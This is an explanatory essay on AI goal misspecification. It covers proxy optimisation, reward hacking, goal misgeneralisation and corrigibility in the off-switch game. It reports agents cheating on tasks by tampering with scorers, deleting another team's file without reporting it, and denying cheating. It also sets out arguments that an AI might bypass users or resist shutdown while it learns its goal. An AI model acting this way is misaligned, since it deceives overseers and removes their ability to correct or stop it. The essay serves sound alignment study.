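An agent can have perfectly coherent preferences and still pursue the wrong thing. Coherence is about how an agent's preferences fit together. Correctness is about whether they match what the people who set the task want, and an agent can have either without the other. The courier and Grace's assistant program, the one that bought a gym membership, can illustrate all four combinations:

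| | Cares about the right things | Cares about the wrong things |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent | A courier that maximises expected utility and gives every broken parcel a 0 | A courier that maximises expected utility and gives a broken parcel a 1 if it arrives on time |
| Incoherent | An assistant that weighs a gym's quality against its price, as its user would, but at a different rate each time | An assistant that weighs the number of classes against the price, at a different rate each time, for a user who only wants to swim |

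At best, the threat of money pumps gives an agent a reason to make its goals coherent, but no reason to correct a wrongly specified goal.

### What the missing breakage costs

The courier's operators left breakage out of its goal. Suppose a parcel breaks with probability 0.3 on the fast route and 0.02 on the slow one, whether or not it is on time, and that a broken parcel is worth 0 to the operators. By the intended goal, the routes are worth

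EU(fast) = 0.7 × 0.94 = 0.658

EU(slow) = 0.98 × 0.70 = 0.686

The operators would choose the slow route. The courier still values the routes at 0.94 and 0.70, so it takes the fast one. It may know exactly how many parcels the potholes break. Better information wouldn't change its choice, because breakage doesn't appear in its utility function.

The omission matters only because it changes which route ranks first. If the fast route broke fewer than 27% of parcels, it would rank first under both goals and nobody would notice the mistake. When the omission does change the ranking, competence makes the outcome worse for the operators. A courier that chose between the routes by tossing a coin would be worth 0.672 per parcel to them, more than one that reliably maximises the function they wrote.

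The operators may have left out breakage because they thought both roads were smooth. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) allows for such mistakes. It calls a reward function misspecified if its author expected it to produce the right behaviour, but at least one policy that is optimal for it in the agent's actual environment doesn't meet the author's expectations. In the paper's example, a supervisor has mixed up two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. Any reward function that would make the agent press the correct switch looks wrong to the supervisor, so none that the supervisor would accept can work. Asking the supervisor more about their values wouldn't help, because the mistake is about the switches.

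### Leaving out something that matters

The courier has only a few routes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, consider an agent that can rearrange the world much more freely. They describe the world by a list of attributes and assume that:

- People's utility is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- The attributes compete for limited resources, so raising one uses resources and lowering one frees them.
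- The agent has a *proxy*, a substitute utility function that is continuous and rises with each attribute it includes, but leaves out at least one.
- Each attribute has a minimum, and the agent eventually pushes its proxy as high as it can go.

Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. People's utility is the sum of the four, and the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy, because the other two are harder to measure. Suppose that no attribute can fall below 0 and that the system starts with low revenue and engagement. It might then go through these stages:

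| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | People's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 3.7 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.5 | 2.8 | 13 | 18.6 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system first uses spare resources, and everybody gains. It then takes resources from diversity and well-being, which is still worthwhile for a while. After the third row, the proxy keeps rising while people's utility falls, and they end up worse off than when they started.

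Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent settles in a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its minimum there. Otherwise the agent could lower one of those attributes slightly and use the freed resources for something in the proxy.

This might be tolerable if the minimum isn't too bad, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concerns attributes that can fall a long way. It assumes that, for every level of utility u, the set of states that fit the resource limit and are worth at least u to people is *compact*. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction either exceeds the resource limit or makes the world worth less than u to people. Then, however low u is and whatever the proxy leaves out, the agent will eventually leave people with a utility of u or less, provided that an omitted attribute can fall low enough. The paper also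 proves the converse, that the guarantee fails for some proxy if the sets aren't compact.

The proof extends the same trade. Among the feasible states worth at least u to people, compactness ensures that one has the highest proxy score. Lowering an omitted attribute in that state frees resources that can be used to raise an attribute in the proxy. The new state has a higher proxy score than any feasible state worth at least u, so it must be worth less than u. An agent that keeps raising its proxy score will eventually pass the maximum for states worth at least u and stay above it, so the states it reaches from then on will be worth less than u.

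In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain when proxies fail. It is too weak because a minimum on what the proxy neglects can limit the loss enough to leave people better off overall. In one example, people value x + y but the agent maximises only x, which leaves x at about 4.25 and y at its minimum of 0. That is a loss if both started at 3, but a small gain if both started at 2. Compactness is too strong because it rules out any utility function with a lowest value, and a limit on how bad things can get doesn't prevent a proxy from failing. The courier's operators have such a utility function, since nothing is worse to them than 0, and their proxy still fails.

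Neth instead assumes that in the states people like best, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. An agent that drives every omitted feature to its minimum therefore can't end up in one of those states, although it may still improve on where it began.

A goal can include every attribute people value and still weigh them wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals it serves and its customers' satisfaction. If it trades one against the other at the wrong rate, it may buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely. The paper proves that for any state where no attribute can rise without another falling, some proxy that rises with every attribute will lead the agent there. This holds even for the state of this kind that people like least. An agent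 with such a proxy always ends up in one of these states, so it at least won't waste anything.

Cross and colleagues also consider proxies that are right almost everywhere. In their railway example, an agent controls two switches, and its values match people's in three of the four possible switch settings. In the fourth, two trains crash. People give the crash a 0 and the agent gives it a 1, so the agent causes it. Cross and colleagues prove that if the world's states vary continuously, a proxy this bad exists no matter how small a share of states it may get wrong, because it needs only a narrow spike of high value at the worst state.

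The limit on losses that Tětek and colleagues proved doesn't cover a proxy like this, but Cross and colleagues prove only that such proxies exist. They expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to serve people well, and they don't estimate how often training would produce a bad one.

Designers can also specify a goal wrongly by adding a reward for a step that helps achieve it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward of this kind can stop an agent from ever completing its task. Suppose the courier's operators add 0.05 for each minute it spends charging, because a charged battery helps with deliveries. If a delivery takes half an hour and earns at most 1, the courier stays at the charger, where it earns 1.5 in the same time.

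### Choosing by noisy estimates

*Why Agent Foundations?* retells a story about a Soviet nail factory. When planners rewarded it for the number of nails, it made tiny, useless ones. When they rewarded it for weight instead, it made nails like lumps of steel. Economists call this Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. The planners' measures left out usefulness, but even a complete measure can mislead if it contains random errors.

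Suppose an agent compares ten options that are in fact equally good. Its estimate of each is off by a random amount, drawn independently from a bell curve with a mean of zero and standard deviation σ. Each estimate is right on average, but the agent picks the highest, which is probably one with a large positive error. On average, the option it picks looks 1.54σ better than it is. Decision analysts call this the *optimiser's curse*, and it gets worse as the agent considers more options:

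| Number of options | Average overestimate of the one that looks best |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ |

The curse can cause bad choices as well as disappointment. Suppose the courier knows that the slow route is worth 0.70 and finds ten unfamiliar tracks, each really worth 0.60. If σ is 0.1, there is an 82% chance that at least one track will look better than the slow route.

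An agent that knows how unreliable its estimates are can correct for this by moving each one towards the average for options of that kind. If the real values of tracks have a mean of m and a standard deviation of τ, and also follow a bell curve, the best guess for a track with estimate e is

m + (τ²/(τ² + σ²)) · (e − m).

In the example, τ is 0, so the courier should value every track at 0.60 and take the slow route. But it needs values for m, τ and σ to work this out, and those values may be wrong too.

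The same problem affects goals when developers train a *reward model* to predict which outputs people will like, and then train an AI system to score well on it. If the reward model's errors follow a bell curve of the same width for every output, the correction formula implies that higher-scoring outputs are still better on average, though by less than the difference in their scores. If very large errors are common enough, the highest scores can be mostly error.

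In practice, heavy optimisation can produce worse results than lighter optimisation. As *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) recounts, Leo Gao and his co-authors found in 2023 that optimising a reward model harder first improved performance on a "gold-standard" measure and then reduced it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes work in which researchers repeatedly retrained the reward model on new human feedback. This slowed the problem, but each round helped less than the one before.

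### Proxies that are safe to optimise

In 2022 Joar Skalse and his co-authors proposed a definition of a proxy that optimisation can't turn against its designers. Let J(π) be the expected utility of a policy π according to the intended goal, and let Ĵ(π) be its expected utility according to the proxy. The proxy is *hackable* if the agent has two policies, π and π′, such that

Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π) but J(π′) < J(π).

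If no such policies exist, the proxy is *unhackable*, meaning that an agent that raises its proxy score never lowers its score on the intended goal.

The courier's proxy is hackable if the fast route breaks 30% of parcels. If that route broke only 10%, it would be worth 0.846 by the intended goal, and both goals would rank it above the slow route. The proxy would then be unhackable if these were the only routes. Adding a motorway that delivers 95% of parcels on time and the rest late, but breaks 90% of all parcels, would make the proxy hackable, because the motorway is worth 0.97 by the proxy and only 0.097 by the intended goal.

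According to Cross and colleagues' summary of the result, essentially no pairs of reward functions are unhackable when every policy is available. To see why, we can represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it leads to each outcome. Expected utility is a weighted sum of these coordinates, so each goal has one direction in which it rises fastest. If the proxy and the intended goal have different directions, an agent that can move in any direction can find a step that raises the proxy and lowers the intended goal. The proxy is safe only if the two directions are identical, so that it ranks policies exactly as the intended goal does, or if one of the goals gives every policy the same expected utility.

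When the agent has only a few policies to choose from, it may be unable to take such a step, so a simplified proxy can be unhackable. This makes it risky to judge a proxy by how well it worked when the agent had fewer options.

### When training produces a different goal

Even a perfect specification doesn't ensure that a trained agent will pursue it. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, criticise the common assumption that training produces a model that satisfies its objective. They list three sources of error:

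- *Approximation error:* the best behaviour is beyond what the model can represent.
- *Estimation error:* the training data differ from the situations the model will meet in use.
- *Optimisation error:* training stops before it finds the best version of the model.

Approximation and optimisation errors make the model worse at meeting its objective without changing the objective. Estimation error changes what the model learns to aim for, because training rewards whatever works on the training data. In an example from Maier and colleagues, an image classifier learned to associate foliage with insects, so it can miss an insect on an unusual background.

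In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that merely coincided with the specified one in training. For example, the courier may have learned in training only to reach the address quickly. If the parcel falls out at the depot gate, this courier drives on to the address, whereas one that pursued the specified goal would go back for the parcel, since arriving with an empty van earns 0. Nobody could have told the two apart from their training, because parcels never fell out then.

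Maier and colleagues conclude that developers need a firm limit on how strongly they optimise general-purpose AI. They argue that the gap between what developers intend and what a model does will probably lead to serious failure under enough optimisation, and that nobody can work out beforehand how much is enough. They are right that the gap is never zero, but this doesn't show whether it consists of scattered blunders or a consistent preference for something else. More training might reduce the blunders, whereas greater competence would make a wrong preference more harmful.

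### Goals in outdated concepts

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes as the agent describes them, and an agent may describe them differently as it learns. Suppose the courier's map shows each address as a single point, and a parcel counts as delivered when it reaches that point. The courier then learns that buildings have lobbies, floors and residents. It could count a parcel as delivered when it reaches the lobby, or only when the resident has it. Both definitions are consistent with the old utility function, so the courier's expected utilities depend on which one it adopts.

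Peter de Blanc called this an *ontological crisis* in 2011. He proposed matching the states of the old model to those of the new one by how they respond to the agent's actions, then transferring the utilities from the old states to the new ones. John Wentworth later pointed out that people have the same difficulty when they specify a goal for an AI. They care about things in their own model of the world that they infer rather than observe directly, such as a friend's happiness. The AI's model may contain nothing that corresponds exactly to these things.

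Abram Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, objects to defining utility over complete descriptions of the universe in terms of our best physics, because the agent would need a new function whenever its understanding of physics improved. He prefers Jeffrey's theory, which assigns desirability to propositions. The courier could then value "the parcel has reached its owner" without any view about what parcels are made of.

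Vanessa Kosoy agreed that the problem was real but thought Jeffrey's theory offered only a hint of a solution. It still needed an explanation of what language the propositions are in and how the agent revises their desirability as it learns. She suggested leaving the utility function in its original, everyday concepts and letting the agent learn finer physics as a more detailed account of how the things those concepts describe behave. Demski doubted that human values use any one set of concepts. An economist's terms and a hippie's talk of "good energy" may both capture something that people value, and reconciling them could take endless philosophical work. Kosoy replied that we should model people's preferences as changing over time, and that an AI would have to learn how they change.

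Kosoy's approach makes prediction easier because an observer can keep using the old utility function as the agent's understanding of physics improves. But it works only if the original concept is clear enough to apply to the new details. If nobody decided whether "delivered" includes being left in the lobby, the observer also needs to know how the courier interprets the word.

### What limits the damage

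A wrong goal does less harm if the agent doesn't optimise it too hard. The recommender in the example would have only helped its users if it had stopped at a proxy score of 10. But it is hard to know when to stop, because the proxy score keeps rising smoothly past that point.

Cross and colleagues suggest using *quantilisers*, which the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantiliser ranks the actions that some default policy might take and picks at random from a top fraction of them. If it picks from the best tenth, it can take any particular action at most ten times as often as the default policy would. So if one in 10,000 default actions is disastrous, the quantiliser's chance of disaster is at most one in 1,000, even if all the disasters rank at the top under the wrong goal. In return, it gives up some performance when the goal is right.

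Restricting what the agent can change also helps. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent leaves every attribute omitted from its proxy unchanged, and otherwise uses people's own utility function, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain for people. They admit that this is hard to arrange, since the agent would have to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed.

Their other remedy is for people to keep updating the proxy so that it always includes the attributes that would add most to people's utility for a given amount of resources. In the recommender example, these are revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5, when people should switch the system off. If the agent never wastes resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often people check on it, this method guarantees improvement until putting resources into any attribute would add about the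 same utility. If the agent might waste resources, it could destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, so the only safe policy is to switch it off at once.

The agent must also accept the updates, unlike the courier that refused to start saving fuel.

### How often AI agents cheat

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on a specified measure in a way that its designers didn't want. In 2026 several groups measured how often AI agents cheat like this. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan, a security startup, tested 20 models, with very different results:

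| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) is the source of the figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash and also describes what counted as cheating. Cheating included tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermined it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent, tasked with freeing space in a shared file store, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

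In July, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that all five models it had tested on cybersecurity tasks sometimes cheated, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking systems outside the task. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs. Most of the models didn't admit to cheating when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

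These rates depend heavily on the instructions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an experiment with 22 models and 23 cybersecurity tasks. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, so they solved only 26.1% of the tasks without cheating. Explicit prohibitions and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more.

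Whether an agent cheats also depends on what other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, when agents had no earlier work to look at, 33% cheated, compared with 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. We therefore can't use a single cheating rate to predict what a model will do in a different setting.

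Cheating rates can reveal features omitted from a specified goal when someone recognises the omission as a broken rule. Vaid's agents were told that passing the tests was the condition for acceptance, so they may have been pursuing exactly what the instructions specified. The models that cheated despite Kouremetis's prohibitions are better evidence that training has produced a goal different from the stated one. But the drop in cheating to 8.5% doesn't show that the other models cared about the rule, because an agent that wanted only to pass would also cheat less after a warning that cheating meant failure.

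The rates also depend on what the testers catch. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that its own figures may leave out cases its detection tool missed. Users' complaints suggest that cheating is only part of the problem. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified reports of agents misbehaving. An AI classifier labelled 6.0% of them as reward hacking and 43.4% as overeagerness.

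Tests for cheating are unlikely to reveal the optimiser's curse or an outdated concept. An agent breaks no rule by honestly choosing a plan that it has overrated, or by leaving a parcel in the lobby because it thinks that counts as delivery. The tests would also miss an omission that the testers share. The courier would have a cheating rate of 0% even though it breaks three parcels in ten, because it takes a permitted road, reports its arrival times truthfully and never touches the scoring system.

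## Agents that are uncertain what their goal is

The courier breaks three parcels in ten because it treats the operators' numbers as its whole goal. It could instead aim at what the operators intended, and treat the numbers as a description of this that may be wrong. It could then be uncertain about its goal in much the same way as it is uncertain about traffic.

An agent like this has several candidate utility functions, u₁, u₂ and so on, and gives each a probability of being the right one. The expected utility of an action A is then

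EU(A) = Σ P(uᵢ) · P_A(W | uᵢ) · uᵢ(W), summing over the candidates uᵢ and the worlds W.

The probability of a world can depend on which candidate goal is right. For example, operators who care about breakage are more likely to complain about broken parcels. This dependence lets the agent learn about its goal by watching people.

Let q be the probability the courier gives to breakage mattering. Using the values of each route under the specified and intended goals,

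EU(fast) = (1 − q) × 0.94 + q × 0.658

EU(slow) = (1 − q) × 0.70 + q × 0.686

The courier takes the fast route, which breaks more parcels, until it is about 89.6% sure that its operators mind about breakage (q ≈ 0.896). The threshold is this high because the slow route is better by only 0.028 if they mind, and worse by 0.24 if they don't.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) notes that an agent that can't learn more about its goal behaves exactly as if it had a single, averaged utility function. When q is 0.5, the courier acts as if it were certain that a broken parcel is worth half as much as an intact one. An observer can therefore ignore the uncertainty unless the agent can reduce it.

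Suppose the courier can ask its operators whether breakage matters, and that they answer truthfully. It then takes whichever route is better:

| | If breakage doesn't matter | If breakage matters | Expected utility when q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the fast route | 0.94 | 0.658 | 0.799 |
| Take the slow route | 0.70 | 0.686 | 0.693 |
| Ask, then take the better route | 0.94 | 0.686 | 0.813 |

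Asking gains 0.014, so the courier will ask only if the loss from delay or annoyance is smaller than that. The gain is at most 0.025, which it reaches when q is about 0.896 and the routes look equally good.

### Treating the specified goal as evidence

The courier needs some way to arrive at q. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, suggest working backwards from the reward that the designers specified. They assume that designers tend to choose a reward that produces good behaviour in the situations they have in mind. In a simplified form,

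P(specified | intended) is proportional to exp(β · V),

where V is how well an agent pursuing the specified goal would do by the intended goal in the designers' test environment, and β is how reliably the designers choose well. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, then gives the probability of each intended goal.

Suppose the courier starts with q at 0.5, and its operators could have included breakage or left it out. If they tested the courier only on smooth roads, it would have taken the fast route and broken nothing either way. Leaving breakage out would then give the courier no evidence about what they want, so q would stay at 0.5.

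If they tested it on the potholed road, the omission is evidence that they don't care about breakage. Operators who cared would have got 0.686 by including it and 0.658 by leaving it out. Operators who didn't care would have got 0.70 by including it and 0.94 by leaving it out. With β at 10, the chance of leaving it out is 43% for operators who care and 92% for those who don't, so q falls to 0.32. With β at 100, q falls to about 0.05.

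Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design on a simulated robot that had to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. Its designer had planned only for grass, dirt and targets, but the test maps were 5% lava. A robot that took the reward literally would drive through the lava. With inverse reward design, the robot could work out that a reward penalising lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so it had no reason to trust the reward it was given when it came to lava.

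The robot chose the route with the best result under the least favourable candidate reward, and so avoided the lava. If it had maximised expected reward, it would have averaged the candidates, and this doubt wouldn't have been enough. It also avoided the lava when it had only raw sensor readings and no category for lava, though the method worked less well when the reward depended on a classifier that sorted all terrain into the three familiar types.

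Under the same rule, the courier would take the slow route if it assigned any nonzero probability to breakage mattering, since the worst case is 0.686 on that route and 0.658 on the fast one. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that such caution would make their robot avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava.

The rule also needs a reference point. Adding 1 to every utility in the candidate that includes breakage doesn't change the goal it represents. But the worst cases become 0.94 for the fast route and 0.70 for the slow one, so the courier switches routes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues deal with this by comparing each route with a fixed alternative, such as staying at the start.

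Inverse reward design assumes that a single reward function is right in both the designers' environment and the real one. Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that the method therefore does not apply to cases like their example of a supervisor who has mixed up two switches. They propose inferring which states the supervisor expects the agent to reach or avoid, since those expectations still make sense when the supervisor is wrong about the switches.

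### The off-switch game

People can also correct an agent while it is working. Researchers study this with *assistance games*, in which a person and an AI both try to achieve the person's goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) specifies that only the person knows the goal at the start. The off-switch game is a very short assistance game. A robot is considering an action with utility U for the person, but it doesn't know U. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

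A rational person who knows U will allow the action if U is positive and press the switch if U is negative. Waiting therefore gives the robot the larger of U and 0. Using E for the average over the robot's beliefs about U, its options are worth

EU(act) = E[U]

EU(switch off) = 0

EU(wait) = E[max(U, 0)]

Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must be true on average, so

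E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Waiting is never worse than the robot's other options. If the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better, because it keeps the possible gain and removes the possible loss.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) retells an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell in which Rob, a software assistant, can book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob assigns equal probability to every utility the booking could have for her between −40 and 60, so booking at once has an expected utility of 10. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice will approve, in which case the booking's average utility is 30. Asking therefore has an expected utility of 0.6 × 30 = 18.

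The result depends on the person's choice giving the robot information about U. If the person pressed the switch at random, regardless of U, waiting would be worth only some fraction of E[U], and the robot would do at least as well by acting or switching itself off.

### People who make mistakes

Neth next supposes that Rob is more confident, and puts the booking's utility between −10 and 90. Booking at once is now worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. If Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε, and Rob has to follow it, asking is worth

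0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 + 0.1 × ε × (−5) = 40.5 − 41ε.

If ε is above about 1.2%, Rob therefore books without asking. In the original example, where Rob was less confident, the same calculation gives 18 − 26ε, and Rob asks unless Alice is wrong more than 31% of the time. An agent that is nearly certain what people want will defer only to people who hardly ever make mistakes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Let π(U) be the probability that the person allows the action, and π′(U) the rate at which this rises with U. The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

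σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(the person overrules the robot's best guess).

The second term is what the robot would lose if people overruled it at random. The first term is larger when the robot is less certain and when people's decisions depend more closely on U. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool has little doubt about what it should do and little reason to trust the toddler's judgement, so it shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

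Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then ignore good evidence about what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that ignoring this evidence loses more value when the robot has more actions to choose from. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) had a machine-learning model infer a person's utilities from error-prone choices. They found that the robot still needed some uncertainty about those utilities to leave its off switch alone.

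Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. If Alice is wrong 2% of the time, asking and having to obey is worth about 39.7 to the confident Rob, but hearing her answer and then deciding is worth 40, because Rob would book whatever she said. Even if she refused, there would be about a 16% chance that she wanted the hotel, and booking gains 45 on average if she wants it and loses only 5 on average if she doesn't. An agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to update correctly never loses by receiving free information, but it may not act on what people tell it. Neth adds that some agents that violate independence would refuse even free information, because they give extra weight to the risk of being misled.

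### People who know less than the agent

The off-switch game assumes that the person knows whether the action is a good idea. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, an AI has some code for deleting files from a user's computer. Only the user knows whether the computer has the old or the new operating system, and only the AI knows which system the code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these utilities:

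| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer has the old system | 3 | −5 |
| Computer has the new system | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits for permission, the user does best to allow the code only on the new system, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the AI runs code for the old system immediately and asks only about code for the new one. The AI therefore has a reason to bypass a perfectly rational user whose goals it shares.

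If the AI could tell the user which code it had, the user would make the right decision every time, and waiting would be worth 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI can always defer to someone who knows everything it knows. However, giving the person only some of the missing information, or letting the person and the AI exchange short messages, can make the AI defer less often. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) studies a similar situation in which only the AI knows how good its proposals are likely to be.

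### When the right goal isn't among the candidates

As long as the fast route looks better, asking gains the courier 0.028q. If the courier assigns zero probability to breakage mattering, q is 0 and asking gains it nothing. It could be very uncertain about other things, such as how much late delivery matters, and still never ask about breakage. Complaints wouldn't change this, because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of exactly 0.

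Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a programming mistake can have the same effect. An AI chooses between a safe action and a risky one. The value of the risky action depends on the person's goal, which is equally likely to be either of two possibilities. In one AI out of ten, a plus sign has replaced a minus sign:

| | First possible goal | Second possible goal |
|---|---|---|
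| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Risky action, correct value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, value in the faulty AI | 2 | 54 |

The faulty AI is uncertain about the person's goal, but it thinks the risky action is better under either possible goal, so it ignores any order to do something else. The person therefore loses 50 in 5% of games, or 2.5 per game on average. Since no game is worth more than 2, the person expects to lose overall, whatever orders they give.

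Adding an ordinary shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty AI ignores that too. If the AI's code forces it to obey the command, the person can order the safe action and shut down any AI that disobeys. The expected value of doing this is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But it fails if the AI can reach its goal by a path on which the command doesn't work. A large reward for shutting down would make even the sound AIs do so immediately. A reward equal to what the AI would otherwise have earned works if avoiding the command would leave the AI worse off, but not if it would leave the AI slightly better off.

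Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes that the robot's beliefs about U are right. One defence of their approach is that a programming mistake could ruin almost any safety method. Carey answers that an off switch is supposed to work when other things have gone wrong, so it should depend on as little of the system as possible. He recommends a small shutdown module whose code people can check thoroughly, in an AI that has no reason to disable it. Thornley's preferential gaps are another attempt to make shutdown independent of what the agent believes about people's goals.

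The list of candidates can also be wrong because people don't have a utility function. *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that being unsure which utility function someone has is different from being unsure whether they have one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people may be unable to weigh some of their values against each other, and that their mistakes follow patterns that a model with random errors misses. Benavoli and colleagues allow for values that can't be weighed against each other by letting the person have several utility functions at once. An agent could include models like this among its candidates, but it would still need the right one, and it can't separate people's goals from their mistakes using their choices alone.

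### After the agent has finished learning

Once the courier knows whether breakage matters, it has no further reason to ask. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that the same is true of shutdown. Suppose an AI has narrowed its goal down to two candidates, and people, who know which is right, are about to switch it off and pursue the goal themselves. Let an outcome designed for the right goal be worth 1 if the AI produces it and 0.7 if people do, and let the best compromise between the two candidates be worth 0.5. The AI then has three options:

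| What the AI does | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Stays on and pursues the compromise | 0.5 |
| Lets people switch it off | 0.7 |
| Stays on, learns which goal is right, then pursues it | Almost 1 |

For an AI that is uncertain of its goal, shutdown is better than acting on a compromise between the candidate goals, but resisting shutdown to learn the goal is better still. A capable AI would see this in advance, so it might resist even while it was uncertain. Making the goal impossible to learn wouldn't help, because people's behaviour would then give the AI no evidence about its goal. It would have no reason to defer to them and would act on a fixed average of the candidate goals.

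Defenders of assistance games reply that if the AI's beliefs are sound, it is right to stay on, since people would get 1 instead of 0.7. They compare it to a parent who rightly ignores what a toddler demands in a tantrum. Resisting shutdown is a mistake only if the AI has the wrong candidate goals or learns from people in the wrong way, which is the problem Carey describes. One defender adds that an AI with a billion years ahead of it could reasonably spend a thousand of them on a single question about its goal, if there were more than a one in a million chance that the answer would double the value of everything it did afterwards.

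The defenders are right that this objection depends on the AI's beliefs being wrong. But nobody knows how to specify a set of candidate goals and a learning rule that are certain to lead to the right goal. This is largely why people want an off switch, and an AI that is confident in the wrong goal is the least likely to let them use it. An AI that expects to learn for a long time may be cautious in the meantime, but only about questions it considers open.

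### Comparing utilities between candidates

Averaging over candidate goals also requires putting their utilities on a common scale. Multiplying a utility function by 10 doesn't change the preferences it represents, so the courier could just as well assign its routes utilities of 6.58 and 6.86 under the goal where breakage matters. It would then take the slow route once q passed about 0.46 instead of 0.896. With q at 0.5, asking would gain it 0.12 instead of 0.014. These changes occur even though the candidate goals and the courier's beliefs about the roads and its operators stay the same.

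People's choices may not determine the scale of their utility function. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns how much butter someone likes in a risotto by seeing which of two recipes they prefer. However many pairs it sees, it can learn only how the person ranks the recipes, not how much more they like one than another. The robot could learn more from choices between lotteries, but it still couldn't learn the scale or zero point of the person's utility function.

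The courier's two candidate goals agree about intact parcels, so it seems natural to assign a utility of 1 under both goals to an intact parcel that arrives on time. This assumes that such a delivery matters equally whether or not the operators care about breakage. Candidates with less in common, such as one that values only speed and one that values only the driver's safety, may have no shared outcome that can set the scale. Someone then has to choose the scale, and an observer needs to know that choice.

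The basic result of the off-switch game holds however the utilities of each candidate goal are scaled. If being switched off is worth 0 under every candidate, then max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, so waiting for a rational person to decide is never worse than acting immediately or switching off. The scale matters once waiting lowers utility or people make mistakes, because the agent then has to weigh a loss under one candidate against a gain under another.

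### Language models that ask for clarification

Researchers have begun to apply these calculations to much larger problems. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero, a system that helped people in the building game Minecraft, where they could have had any of more than 10^400 goals.

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models decide whether to ask a user for more details by comparing the expected gain in utility with the effort of answering. They tested this method on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. It matched or beat the best methods hand-tuned for each task, by up to 1.36 points of utility when questions took a lot of effort to answer.

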